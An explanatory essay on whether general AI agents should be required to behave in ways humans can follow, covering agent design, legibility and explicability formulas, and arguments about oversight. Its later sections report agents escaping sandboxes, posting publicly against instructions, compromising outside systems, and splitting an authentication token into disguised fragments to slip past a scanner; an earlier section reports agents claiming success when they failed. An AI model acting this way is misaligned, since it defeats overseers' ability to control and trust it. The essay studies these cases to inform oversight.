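# Should highly general AI agents be required to behave in ways humans can understand?

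## What general agents do, and what there is to understand

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a task by taking a series of actions in other software, with limited supervision. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An agent's environment is the software it acts in, such as a browser, an email account, a code repository, or a terminal (the text window where programmers type commands). Some agents now work in nearly any environment a person can use, which raises the question of whether they should be required to behave understandably. An agent behaves understandably if a person can tell what it is doing and why, and roughly what it will do next. Policy documents often call this property legibility.

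Whether that is a sensible thing to require depends a good deal on what an agent's work looks like close up.

### The agent loop

*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unapproved agents on company computers, distinguishes chatbots, which answer, from agents, which act. A loop turns a chatbot into an agent. A program around the model, called the harness, sends the model its task and a history of everything that has happened so far. The model writes some reasoning and then an action in a form the harness can execute. The harness executes the action, adds the result to the history and sends everything back to the model, repeating this until the model's output marks the task as complete. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026) describes this as a thought-action-observe loop and traces it to ReAct, a method from 2022. The "thought" is the chain of thought,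 the text in which a model reasons before it acts or answers.

*Sapien* (2026), a paper on controlling what agents may do, gives the example task "execute the bank transfer that I emailed Alice about". In one possible run, the model first searches the mailbox, though the user never told it to, and the harness returns the email. The model then makes a transfer using the amount and account number in the email. The bank confirms the transfer, and the model ends the run. A fixed automation script could carry out the same two steps, but if the search found nothing, it would fail or carry on regardless, whereas an agent can try something else. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, distinguishes agents from such scripts by this ability to revise.

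*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) writes the arrangement as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment and U the user or institution that hands over the task. The notation is useful because people tend to attribute behaviour to the model alone, although the same model will act differently if given different commands or feedback. A rule about how agents behave could therefore bind the company that trains the model, the company that builds the harness, or whoever controls the permissions in the environment.

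### What makes an agent general

Some agents act through a fixed set of tools. Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, give the example of a simple banking agent with four tools, for reading a balance, withdrawing, depositing and transferring money. Developers usually build checks into each tool, and anyone can read the list of tools to see what the agent might do.

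A coding agent has a command line instead of such a list, and it writes and runs its own scripts. It can install or write tools it lacks, and it can learn unfamiliar software by querying it and reading the error messages. Ivanov and colleagues tested this by putting an agent into Odoo, a program that companies use to run sales, stock and staffing. They gave the agent a command line, a database login and rudimentary examples of five data types, but not full documentation. Running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model well behind today's best, it still scored above 80% on ten easy scenarios, such as creating sales orders and picking the cheapest vendor. It broke down on harder scenarios with many interacting constraints.

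A highly general agent is one system that works in many environments with no fixed list of actions. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) counts command-line agents such as Claude Code and OpenClaw in this class because of the range of tasks they support. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), a public database of deployed agents, lists four marks of an agentic system: its actions affect the world with little human mediation, it acts as if pursuing an objective, it plans over many steps, and it can reach a goal without being told precisely how. The last of these, which the index calls underspecification, matters at least as much here as generality. If an agent has this property and an open-ended set of actions, the person who sets the task may have no idea which of a great many routes it will take.

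By late 2026 such agents do a wide range of work. The journalist Jeremy Caplan (2026), in *How I'm Using AI Agents*, tried a dozen consumer products; one booked a trip on Amtrak's website, and another found an appointment in a buried email and flagged, unprompted, that it was missing from the calendar. At the harder end, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes software migrations that its engineers could not otherwise have completed, three working electronic devices designed from scratch, and a formalization of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Progress at operating ordinary desktop software has been quick. On OSWorld, a test of exactly that, Zhu and Cai give the original results as under 12.2% for the best agent and 72.4% for humans. In June 2026 R&D World (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 85% on a revised version of the test. (At 85%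 a task, with independent errors, an agent gets through ten in a row about one time in five.)

For longer work, the usual measure is the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes human experts, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites The Information and puts the time horizon of recent models at about a human work week, doubling every 3.6 months.

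Agents' judgment lags behind their other abilities. METR had models design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents inside OpenAI finish 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the systems that serve models. Naam (2026) writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80% reliability, task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times longer than OpenAI's in-house data support. People therefore have to oversee agents that are capable but uneven, which is harder than overseeing agents that are simply weak.

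METR also notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. They often write code in one go that a person would build up piece by piece, so an observer has fewer steps to follow, each of which does more.

### One storage bill, three plans

Suppose a company's storage bill has gradually risen, mostly because of 40,000 old files that nobody opens. A finance manager asks an agent to reduce the bill. Three plans would each reduce it by the same amount.

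The agent could go through the files as an employee would, checking the date on each and moving the old ones to a cheaper archive. Anyone watching understands what it is doing after a few files and can guess what comes next. If the agent moves something it shouldn't, a person can stop it and move that file back. But at two seconds a file, the job takes about 22 hours, and hardly anyone would watch to the end.

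The agent could instead write a short script and run it over all 40,000 files. A programmer who reads the script first can foresee nearly everything it will do, probably better than the person watching files move one at a time, but the finance manager, who doesn't read code, can foresee very little. A mistake in the line that selects old files affects thousands of them at once, and putting them back takes a second script and a list of their original locations.

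The remaining option is to change a retention setting, which controls how long the storage service keeps files, so that the old ones are deleted in 30 days. This single action takes a second, and nothing looks different for a month. Anyone with the right access can change the setting back before day 30. After that, the files are gone unless the company has backups.

How easily a person can follow a plan, foresee its effects and undo them are separate questions, and a plan can be easy in one respect but hard in another. The retention change is the simplest of the three plans to describe, but it is the only one with a permanent effect, so counting steps would be a poor way to tell which plan needs a person's attention. The finance manager's request gave no reason to prefer any of the three.

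### Actions, records and reasoning

If the finance manager wants to understand what the agent is doing, there are three things to look at. The actions are what the agent does to the environment, such as moving files or changing a setting. The action record is the log of those actions, including commands, tool calls and messages. The reasoning is the chain of thought that comes before the actions, such as "nobody has opened these files in three years, so deleting them is the cheapest fix".

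Each of these three reveals different facts, as two failures from the Odoo tests show. In one scenario, company policy allowed orders only from American vendors. The agent understood the policy, but the code it wrote never checked vendors' addresses. Instead, it kept vendors whose names contained words like "American", "Northern" or "Catalyst". Someone who read only the agent's reasoning would have found nothing wrong.

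The other case went wrong in the opposite way. The agent had to scrap circuit boards with condensation damage, and it inferred from the damage that they must be in a fridge, when they were in the warehouse with all the others. It searched for stock in a fridge that did not exist, found nothing, and concluded that somebody had already discarded the boards. The code worked as intended but relied on a false belief about where the boards were, and a log that shows a search with no results gives little cause for alarm.

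Ivanov and colleagues add that the agent "almost always reported success", whether or not it had succeeded. They could detect the failures only because a separate program compared the final database with the correct one. Zhu and Cai similarly warn that a persuasive transcript is weaker evidence than a verified final state across repeated trials. An overseer who wants to know what happened to the 40,000 files should, if possible, check the files directly.

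How useful a record is also depends on the environment. Zhu and Cai call application programming interfaces, through which one program sends another a structured request, the most legible way for an agent to act, because each request names an operation and its arguments. If the agent changes the retention setting this way, the record can show the setting's name and the number 30. If it uses the settings page, the record might hold a mouse click at some screen position and two keystrokes, which a reader would need the screenshot to understand. Terminals leave fairly readable records. Bin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Terminal Agents* that commands return text (outputs, error codes, lists of changed lines) that a person can inspect afterwards. But a log that shows only that the agent ran a file named "cleanup" is useless unless the harness also saved the file.

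None of this involves looking inside the model. That is the work of a separate research programme, interpretability, in which researchers study a network's internal computations and try to work out which of them produce a given output. An administrator can follow every step of the retention change without knowing anything about neural networks, and a researcher who fully understood the model's internals might still not know that the old files include contracts the company must legally keep. Chain of thought is closer to behaviour than to internals because anyone can read it, but how far it reflects what determined the action is a separate question.

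### Who needs to understand

The finance manager is the user, who sets the task and mostly needs to know whether the agent has understood the request and whether it is about to do something regrettable. The IT department is the operator, which deploys the agent and sets its permissions. Because the agent may run hundreds of times a day, the operator cares less about any single file than about whether the agent stays within bounds and whether the operator can halt it.

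An auditor comes from outside, often after the fact, and has time to read. Auditors can get considerable access. OpenAI supplied GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought for METR's evaluation of the model before its release (METR, 2026). OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text of METR's summary. Much less information has been public. Of the 67 agents that Casper and colleagues documented at the end of 2024, 13 had a published safety policy and 6 had public reports of an external safety evaluation.

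The user, operator and auditor are all overseers, meant to follow what the agent does and have it stopped if necessary. Other people are affected by the agent but have no oversight role. Suppose a colleague in the legal department keeps signed contracts in one of the old folders. She didn't ask for a smaller bill, she can't see the action record, and under the retention plan she may find out on day 31. Zhu and Cai deliberately distinguish affected people like her from the user who delegates the task, and argue that those affected need their own channels for notice, objection and remedy. She could notice in time only what the agent visibly does in the software they share. She might see files being moved one by one, but would almost certainly miss a changed setting.

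### Three views

People who accept all of the above still disagree about what to require. One view is that the behaviour itself must be understandable, so an agent should choose a plan people can follow and foresee, even if another plan would be faster or cheaper. A more permissive view is that an agent may use any plan that works, provided its records and reasoning are readable enough for an overseer to check what it did and why. A third view is that people should judge agents by their results and set hard limits on what they can access or change, but don't need to be able to follow how agents reach those results.

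## How researchers define understandable behaviour

A rule that agents must choose plans people can follow and foresee would need to define "follow" and "foresee". Roboticists proposed definitions more than ten years ago, for a robot arm working beside a person. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) argued that moving as people expect and making intentions clear are different properties that often conflict. Engineers had tended to assume that a robot with the first property would also have the second.

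The robot arm's motion is predictable if it matches what an observer would expect, knowing which object the robot is after. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the object can work it out quickly and confidently by watching the arm move. The term "goal-legible" distinguishes this robotics sense of "legible" from the broader one in policy documents.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare this to handwriting. People write a diary in their usual scrawl, as a friend would expect, but write more carefully when someone else has to read the page. In the paper's example with the robot arm, a green object and a red one stand close together. People expect the arm to reach straight for the green one, but for much of the way that motion could be a reach for either. If the arm first swings out on the side away from the red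 object, the motion looks a little odd but reveals the target almost at once.

### The two formulas

Both definitions start from a cost, C, which measures how inefficient a movement looks to the observer. In the simplest case it is the length of the path. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that people expect robots to move efficiently, and that they find a movement exponentially less likely as its cost goes up:

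predictability(ξ) = exp(−C[ξ])

Here ξ (xi) is a trajectory, the path of the hand from start to finish, and exp is the exponential function. A path with a cost of 0 scores 1, one with a cost of 1 scores 0.37, and one with a cost of 2 scores 0.14.

For goal legibility, the observer has a list of possible goals and has seen only part of the path. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the probability of each goal:

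P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−(C[path so far] + V(Q, G) − V(S, G)))

G is one of the possible goals, and P(G) is how likely the observer thought it was before the arm moved. S is where the hand started and Q is where it is now. V is the lowest cost of any path between two points, so V(Q, G) is the lowest cost of reaching the goal from the hand's current position. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the observer calculates the right-hand side for every goal and then scales the results to add up to 1.

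The inner bracket is the size of the detour, meaning the cost of the whole trip minus the lowest possible cost, if the hand is going to G. Suppose the path so far implies a detour of 0.5 if the hand is going to the green object and 2.5 if it is going to the red one. If the two objects were equally likely at first, the odds on green are now exp(2) to 1, a probability of about 88%.

The score for a whole movement is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal, with more weight on the early part:

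legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

G* is the true goal, t is time, and f(t) is the weight at time t. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the movement. The weight is then greatest at the start and falls to zero at the end, when the hand has reached the object and observers no longer need clues about the goal. Dividing by the total weight keeps the score between 0 and 1.

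### Archive or delete

The same reasoning works for software if the observer can put a probability on each action. Take the agent that has to reduce a storage bill by dealing with 40,000 old files, and suppose the finance manager thinks it equally likely to archive them or delete them. The agent creates a folder named "archive". She reckons that an agent would do this with probability 0.6 if it were archiving, and 0.02 if it were deleting (it might want somewhere to keep a list of what it had removed). Her new probability of archiving is

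(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.30 ÷ 0.31 ≈ 0.97

If the agent had listed the old files instead, she would have learned nothing. It would need the list either way, so the two probabilities are equal and she stays at 50%, however long she watches it list files.

*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) turns this comparison into a score for single actions, for robots that have to infer a person's goal, respond to their input at every moment, and can't plan a whole path in advance. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the action's likelihood under the inferred goal and its likelihood under the most easily confused alternative. If we treat archiving as the inferred goal, the folder has a ratio of 30 and a score of about 3.4, while the listing has a ratio of 1 and a score of 0.

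The order of the actions also affects the score. Suppose the job has three steps (list the files, create the folder, move the files) with weights of 3, 2 and 1, and the last step doesn't change the manager's probabilities. If the agent lists the files first, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.97 and 0.97, and the plan scores 0.73. If it creates the folder first, the plan scores 0.97. Both plans use the same actions and produce the same result, so the clearer one takes no extra work. Swinging an arm wide takes extra movement, so clarity may sometimes be easier to achieve in software.

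### How far exaggeration helps

Dragan and Srinivasa tested their definitions on 432 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The participants watched slowed-down videos of a figure reaching for one of two objects close together. The figure was a simulated dot, a two-armed robot named HERB, or a human whose head the researchers had cropped out to hide the person's gaze. Each figure made one direct reach and one exaggerated reach.

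Some participants knew the goal, drew the path they expected, and then rated from 1 to 7 how well the video matched it. On average, they rated the direct reach 0.8 points higher than the exaggerated one. Others didn't know the goal and stopped the video as soon as they thought they could identify it. They scored more for earlier correct answers and nothing for wrong ones. The exaggerated reach averaged 6.75 and the direct one 5.73, while random guessing would have scored about 2.5. The direct reach therefore matched expectations better, but the exaggerated one made the goal easier to identify, although the type of reach accounted for only about 2% of the variation in either measure.

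HERB was an exception, because people found its exaggerated reach at least as expected as its direct one. The researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for the bottle, and each imagined a different motion. One thought the hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another thought the robot could move only one joint at a time. In terms of the formulas, each observer had a different C.

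The legibility formula doesn't limit how much a robot can exaggerate its motion, because it counts only the difference between detours. An arm that swings absurdly wide still scores well if its path would be an even bigger detour for the other goal. Dragan and Srinivasa show that with two goals, a program that maximizes legibility can make the path more and more inefficient without limit. They therefore capped the path's inefficiency at a value β and called the permitted range a "trust region".

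The researchers tested seven caps on exaggeration with the simulated dot, from no exaggeration up to β = 320. They recruited 320 people, each of whom saw one version, and used 297 of the responses. Legibility rose until β = 40 and then levelled off, without the fall the researchers had predicted at high values. But many people who saw the wildest motion either answered at once or waited until the dot arrived, so the score was a poor measure of how legible the motion was between those points. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of the motion and then named the goal. They were more successful and more confident at β = 40 than at either extreme, and those who saw the wildest version were much more inclined to think the robot was going for neither object. The evidence that exaggeration eventually confuses people therefore comes from the smaller study, which was designed after disappointing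 results in the main one, though the "neither" result is strong.

In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) reports that people and a robot also worked better together on a physical task when the robot moved predictably or legibly. Dragan extends the same mathematics to deception.

### Matching what the observer expects

Most of what a software agent does is a sequence of separate actions rather than motion, and researchers in AI planning study this kind of problem. Their main concept for understandable behaviour is explicability. *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes in sharp, calculated moves. This may be the best way given the car's sensors, but a passenger who imagines herself driving thinks it reckless.

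A plan is explicable if it is close to one the observer would have expected. Kulkarni and colleagues look for the plan that minimizes

c(π) + δ(π, π′)

where π is the agent's plan, c(π) is what it costs to carry out, π′ is the nearest plan that the observer expects, and δ is the distance between the two. They build δ from three comparisons. The simplest, action distance, is 1 minus the number of actions the plans share divided by the number that appear in either. Another does the same for causal links, where one action produces what the next one needs. The last compares the state of the world after each step. To combine them, the researchers asked people to mark every action in a set of sample plans as expected or not, and fitted a formula that predicts those marks from the distances.

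Suppose the finance manager expects the agent to list the files, check their dates, create an archive folder and move the files into it. A plan to list the files, write a script and run it shares one of the six distinct actions across the two plans, so its action distance is 0.83. A plan to list the files, check their dates and delete them shares two of five, for a distance of 0.6. By this measure, deleting the files is closer to what she expects than archiving them with a script. Comparing the resulting states would partly correct this, since only the second plan removes the files. But distance from expectation does not measure harm, so a rule that relied on it would have to account for harm separately.

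The vocabulary is confusing because Dragan and colleagues had also defined predictability as a match with expectation. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) separate the terms in *Explicability?*. In planning, a plan is predictable if an observer who knows the goal and has seen the first few actions can tell how the plan will continue. An explicable plan can be unpredictable. For example, the manager might find it equally natural for the agent to archive the oldest files first or the largest first, and have no idea which it will do. A plan can also be predictable without being explicable, if the agent starts with a strange action that leaves only one way to continue.

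### One observer, three measures

The measures so far rest on different assumptions about what the observer knows. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, derive all of them from a single imagined observer. She has several models of the agent in mind, each a bundle of goals, abilities and beliefs, and gives each a probability. She also keeps a little probability for M0, the possibility that none of her models is right. Under M0 every course of action is about equally likely, as if the agent were acting at random. She updates all these probabilities after each action, and the measures can be read off from the result:

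- explicability is 1 − P(M0 | actions so far);
- goal legibility is the total probability of her models that contain the true goal;
- predictability is the probability she gives to the actions that the agent will in fact take next, averaged over her models.

Dragan and colleagues had in effect set the probability of M0 to zero, which is why their formula rewarded absurd detours. In the storage example, suppose the agent adds the word "keep" to the names of all 40,000 files. This is unlikely under either goal, but less unlikely if the agent is archiving (probability 0.001, say) than if it is deleting (0.00001). If the manager considers only those two goals, she must conclude with 99% confidence that it is archiving. If she instead starts with 45% on each goal and 10% on "something else", under which renaming has a probability of 0.01, she ends up 69% sure that the agent is doing something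 she hasn't thought of.

People do seem to reason like this. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the same work, describes a study in which participants saw part of an office robot's route and had to name its goal. They knew that it might be fetching coffee or mail, or doing some other job, and the picture also showed a plant and a bin. One route made such a wide detour that the robot could no longer reach the mail, so on the older definition it pointed clearly to coffee. Of the 30 people who saw it and passed an attention check, 27 answered that the robot was after neither. When the robot took an ordinary route towards the coffee, 28 out of 31 named the goal correctly. The instructions invited people to think of other jobs, but anyone watching a general agent would already have reason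 to do so.

The office robot also shows why the measures conflict. If it sets off along a route that is equally good for coffee and mail, its behaviour is explicable but doesn't reveal its goal. If it starts with a detour that makes little sense for either errand but leaves only one sensible way to continue, the observer can predict its next moves quite well without knowing the goal. Each measure is based on a different belief the observer holds, and an action that improves one belief may do nothing for the others or make them worse. Similarly, if the storage agent sets the retention period to 30 days, a manager who expected archiving will find this inexplicable, but if she understands the setting, she can predict what will happen to the files.

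In the 2020 studies, participants also rated how surprising they found a robot's roundabout route on two nearly identical maps, one of which offered more good alternatives. They found the route more surprising on that map, rating it 8.2 out of 10, against 7.6 on the other. Only 22 people's answers counted, and the result barely reached statistical significance. If this result holds, it is a particular problem for general agents, because they almost always have other ways to do a job, and people find an odd choice more surprising when there were more good alternatives.

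### Explaining instead of conforming

An explicable agent gives up some efficiency to match what people expect. It could instead keep its best plan and change their expectations. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a robot named Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it drives. Someone who doesn't know this expects Fetch to pick up a block and drive off, so the tuck looks like a wasted step. If Fetch did what the person expected, it might topple over. If it explains only that moving requires a tucked arm, the person will also see its plan as the best one.

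To find that fact, a program lists each model's statements about the starting situation, the goal, and what each action requires, what it changes and how much effort it takes. It begins with the person's list and alters one statement at a time to agree with the robot's, until the robot's plan takes the least effort of any plan under the altered list. The explanation is the smallest set of alterations that achieves this. Giving the person every difference would also work, but few people could take it all in. After a short explanation, however, something the person learns later may make another plan look better again. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define a longer kind of explanation that no later correction can undo.

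The finance manager may expect the agent to check files one by one because she thinks somebody has to open each one to see whether it is still in use. If she learns that the storage service records when each file was last opened, the script may be enough to satisfy her.

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study* (2018) tested whether people explain things to each other in this way. Participants could see both a correct map and the one their teammate was using, and they explained 12 plans by marking changes on their teammate's map. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) reports that people in such studies understood explanations of this type and thought them necessary. In these tasks, both models fitted on a screen.

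Outside the laboratory, the agent would first have to know what the person believes. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that it does. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls this assumption unrealistic because people don't want to spell out their entire mental model for a machine. It instead uses a language model to guess from the user's question where the user's mental model differs from the agent's.

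The other difficulty is that every change moves the person towards the agent's model, whether or not that model is right. The agent that looked for damaged circuit boards in a fridge that didn't exist could have given a flawless explanation by this standard just by saying that the boards were in the fridge. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for the person to argue instead of accepting the correction, but she can do that only if she happens to know that the agent is wrong.

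An agent can combine conforming to people's expectations with explaining its behaviour. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) describe planners that conform where this takes little extra effort and explain the rest.

### From a robot arm to an office system

Part of the mathematics carries over easily. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) defines the most legible plan as the one whose actions bring the observer's beliefs about the goal as close as possible to the truth, which requires no geometry. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) uses a version that scores each action on its own, so that an observer can infer the goal from the current situation and action without having seen the earlier ones. This would suit someone who checks on the storage agent in the ninth hour of a 22-hour job.

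The list of goals is harder to transfer. There were two objects on the table, but an agent that has to lower a bill might also compress the files, cancel an unused account or move everything to another supplier. M0 accounts for the observer's surprise but doesn't identify the goal she missed. Even a complete list may not be enough. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) had language models act as the observer while blocks were moved on a table, with every candidate goal written out. In one case the model narrowed 21 candidates down to 8 and was wrong. In another it rated all of them equally likely because no action was distinctive. It did well once it had seen a sequence of moves that clearly built one particular stack.

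Inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour also requires assuming that it knows its surroundings and acts sensibly on what it knows. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that people can be fairly sure animals are driven to feed, flee, fight and mate. With a language model, they are often unsure both what it wants (if it wants anything) and what it believes, and many combinations of wants and beliefs would produce the same action. Someone who saw only the search for the fridge might reasonably have concluded that the task was about fridges. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes experiments that measure how an agent's actions relate to its beliefs and preferences. The researchers put an agent in a small grid described in text, where the best move is always known, estimate what it believes and prefers, and check whether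 its moves follow from those beliefs and preferences.

A full forecast of an agent's behaviour may be too much to ask for. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines two standards of predictability for an agent that moves into a new environment. Its behaviour is strongly predictable if an observer can rule out every decision except one, and weakly predictable if she can rule out at least one. To rule out a decision, she must find an alternative that the agent would prefer under every internal model consistent with its past behaviour. The usefulness of weak predictability depends on which decision she can rule out. A finance manager who could be certain that an agent would never delete files without a backup might not care much what else it did.

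Whether behaviour is understandable also depends on who is observing it. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues note that, for a robot arm, one can reasonably assume people expect short paths. For tasks, expectations vary so much that a model learned from a crowd may be of little use for any one person. The script that puzzles the finance manager is what the IT department would expect. New users' expectations can be even less accurate. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a small study of people trying commercial agents for the first time, some thought they had to break a task into steps and hand these over one by one. The questionnaire in *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) measures how well users feel they can predict a system, but they may be wrong.

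Finally, the arm was in plain view, but much of what an agent does in software is not. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) studies a simple version of this problem, in which the observer sees only a few cells of a grid. The planning program takes account of where the agent will come into view. In one layout, an agent heading for the left-hand goal avoids going straight to a certain visible cell, because appearing there would make the middle goal seem slightly more likely to the observer. In an office, the colleague in the legal department can see the shared folders and little else, while the IT department can also read the log. The same plan can therefore be legible to one person and invisible to another, so a legibility score means little unless researchers specify the observer.

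Policy documents avoid most of these problems by asking for explanations of an agent's work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines legibility as the capacity to represent an agent's planning, choice of tools and intermediate reasoning in terms that operators, users and affected outsiders can follow. Its guidance tells developers to build interfaces that explain each stage of the work. An agent that changed the retention setting and clearly explained why could meet that standard even if it did nothing the finance manager expected. A robot arm that swings wide of the red object is legible in the older sense, even though it gives no explanation.

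## The view that the behaviour itself must be understandable

The main argument for this view is about safety, and it has five steps:

1. A general agent will meet situations that nobody tested.
2. So its safety depends partly on people overseeing it while it runs.
3. An overseer can intervene only if they can tell what the agent is doing and what comes next.
4. Some actions are irreversible.
5. So agents should act in ways people can follow, even at some cost.

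Steps 1, 3 and 4 are empirical, so evidence could show that any of them is wrong. Step 2 is mostly empirical, but it also depends on how much risk people are willing to accept. Step 5 is a value judgement about how to weigh lost performance against harm, and the two often fall on different people.

### Situations nobody tested

A developer can test a banking agent with four tools fairly thoroughly, but not a general agent with a command line, especially when the software around it keeps changing.

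OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which behaved in ways that the company's earlier tests had not revealed. In one task, the model found an improvement in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post the result only on Slack, a workplace chat program, but it followed the contest's instructions to post on GitHub, a public site for code. Its sandbox, a sealed-off area, was meant to block outside access, but the model found a way out within an hour. Earlier models had stayed inside only because they gave up at that point, so their behaviour was poor evidence of what a more persistent model would do.

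More testing helps less than one might hope. *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?*, an essay on what tests can establish, imagines a charity whose agent leaks no donor details in 10,000 tests. This result doesn't show that the agent will never leak them in use, let alone that it can't. If the tests were a fair sample of real use, 10,000 clean runs would give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. An operator who runs the agent 300 times a day could then see a failure about every 11 days. If real use differs from the tests, even that bound is unreliable. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) makes the general point that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it.

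Step 1 therefore looks sound. It doesn't immediately follow that people must oversee the agent, since they could restrict what it can reach instead, but restrictions can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their isolation during cybersecurity tests and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told the agents to target Hugging Face, and they got past the existing controls. The tests ran with reduced safeguards, so someone who favours hard limits can fairly reply that OpenAI should have built better limits, but step 2 needs only the claim that limits sometimes fail. Still, if an agent works on a disposable copy of some files and can't reach anything else, its operator might reasonably decide not to watch it.

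### When an overseer can step in

Step 3 is too strong as it stands, because people can stop an agent without understanding it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out the company's safeguards from training to public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article, OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the work stops automatically, whether or not anyone knows what the model was trying to do.

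That works when there is a clear line, such as no internet access. In an office, most of an agent's actions are permitted, and the danger is that they add up to something nobody would have approved. In an example from OpenAI, a model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem, and a scanner blocked its command because it contained an authentication token, which works like a password. The model split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them when the program ran. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so OpenAI built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session.

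This case supports step 3, but not necessarily a rule about behaviour. The model's reasoning and its comments to the user showed plainly that it was getting around the scanner, so anyone who read them could have caught it, even if the commands themselves looked harmless.

Understandable behaviour may also help people stop an agent sooner. On September 20, 2026, an agent working on a search task used a misconfigured address-lookup system to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing it three minutes later, but the work stopped only after 2.5 hours. More understandable behaviour could have shortened the delay if much of it was spent working out what the agent was doing, but if the time went on stopping the agent, a faster way to shut it down would have been just as good.

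A person also cannot follow everything that agents do. OpenAI has put 10,000 agents to work together on one mathematical problem, and an overseer of such a group would mostly see the few cases that a monitoring program picks out. A more defensible version of step 3 is that understanding lets people intervene earlier and stop work unnecessarily less often. Whether overseers manage this is an empirical question.

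### Irreversible actions

OpenAI closed the GitHub post quickly, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.7. The spread did little damage because the post contained a useful training method, but closing the post would have been just as ineffective if it had contained a customer list.

The best reason to care about behaviour as well as records is that some actions can't be undone. Even a perfect log can't restore a deleted contract. If a storage agent changes the retention setting, a finance manager has 30 days to notice before the files are deleted, but if it deletes them at once, she has to anticipate the deletion to prevent it.

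Still, this reasoning covers only some of what an agent does. It might justify requiring agents to be understandable only just before an irreversible step, but those steps are hard to recognize. The command that sends code to a private store may differ from the one that publishes it only in the address. In another of OpenAI's examples, a model whose commands kept freezing tried to kill every process it had permission to kill on that machine. The command timed out, and OpenAI rated the incident low in severity. How much such a command destroys depends on what else is running and whether anyone has saved that work, which the agent may not know.

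### What to give up

Someone can accept steps 1 to 4 and still reject step 5, because those steps show at most that overseers need to understand an agent in time. An agent might meet that need by announcing its plan and waiting for approval, or a program might monitor its reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says such monitoring could be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, but may be fragile when training methods change. Defenders of step 5 therefore need a sixth, unstated premise, that these alternatives are not dependable enough, and much of the disagreement is about that premise.

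The finance manager gains if the agent takes one second instead of 22 hours, while her colleague in the legal department may lose her contracts. People who give extra weight to those who never agreed to a risk will sacrifice more performance, speed or money to keep an agent understandable than people who count only the total gains and losses.

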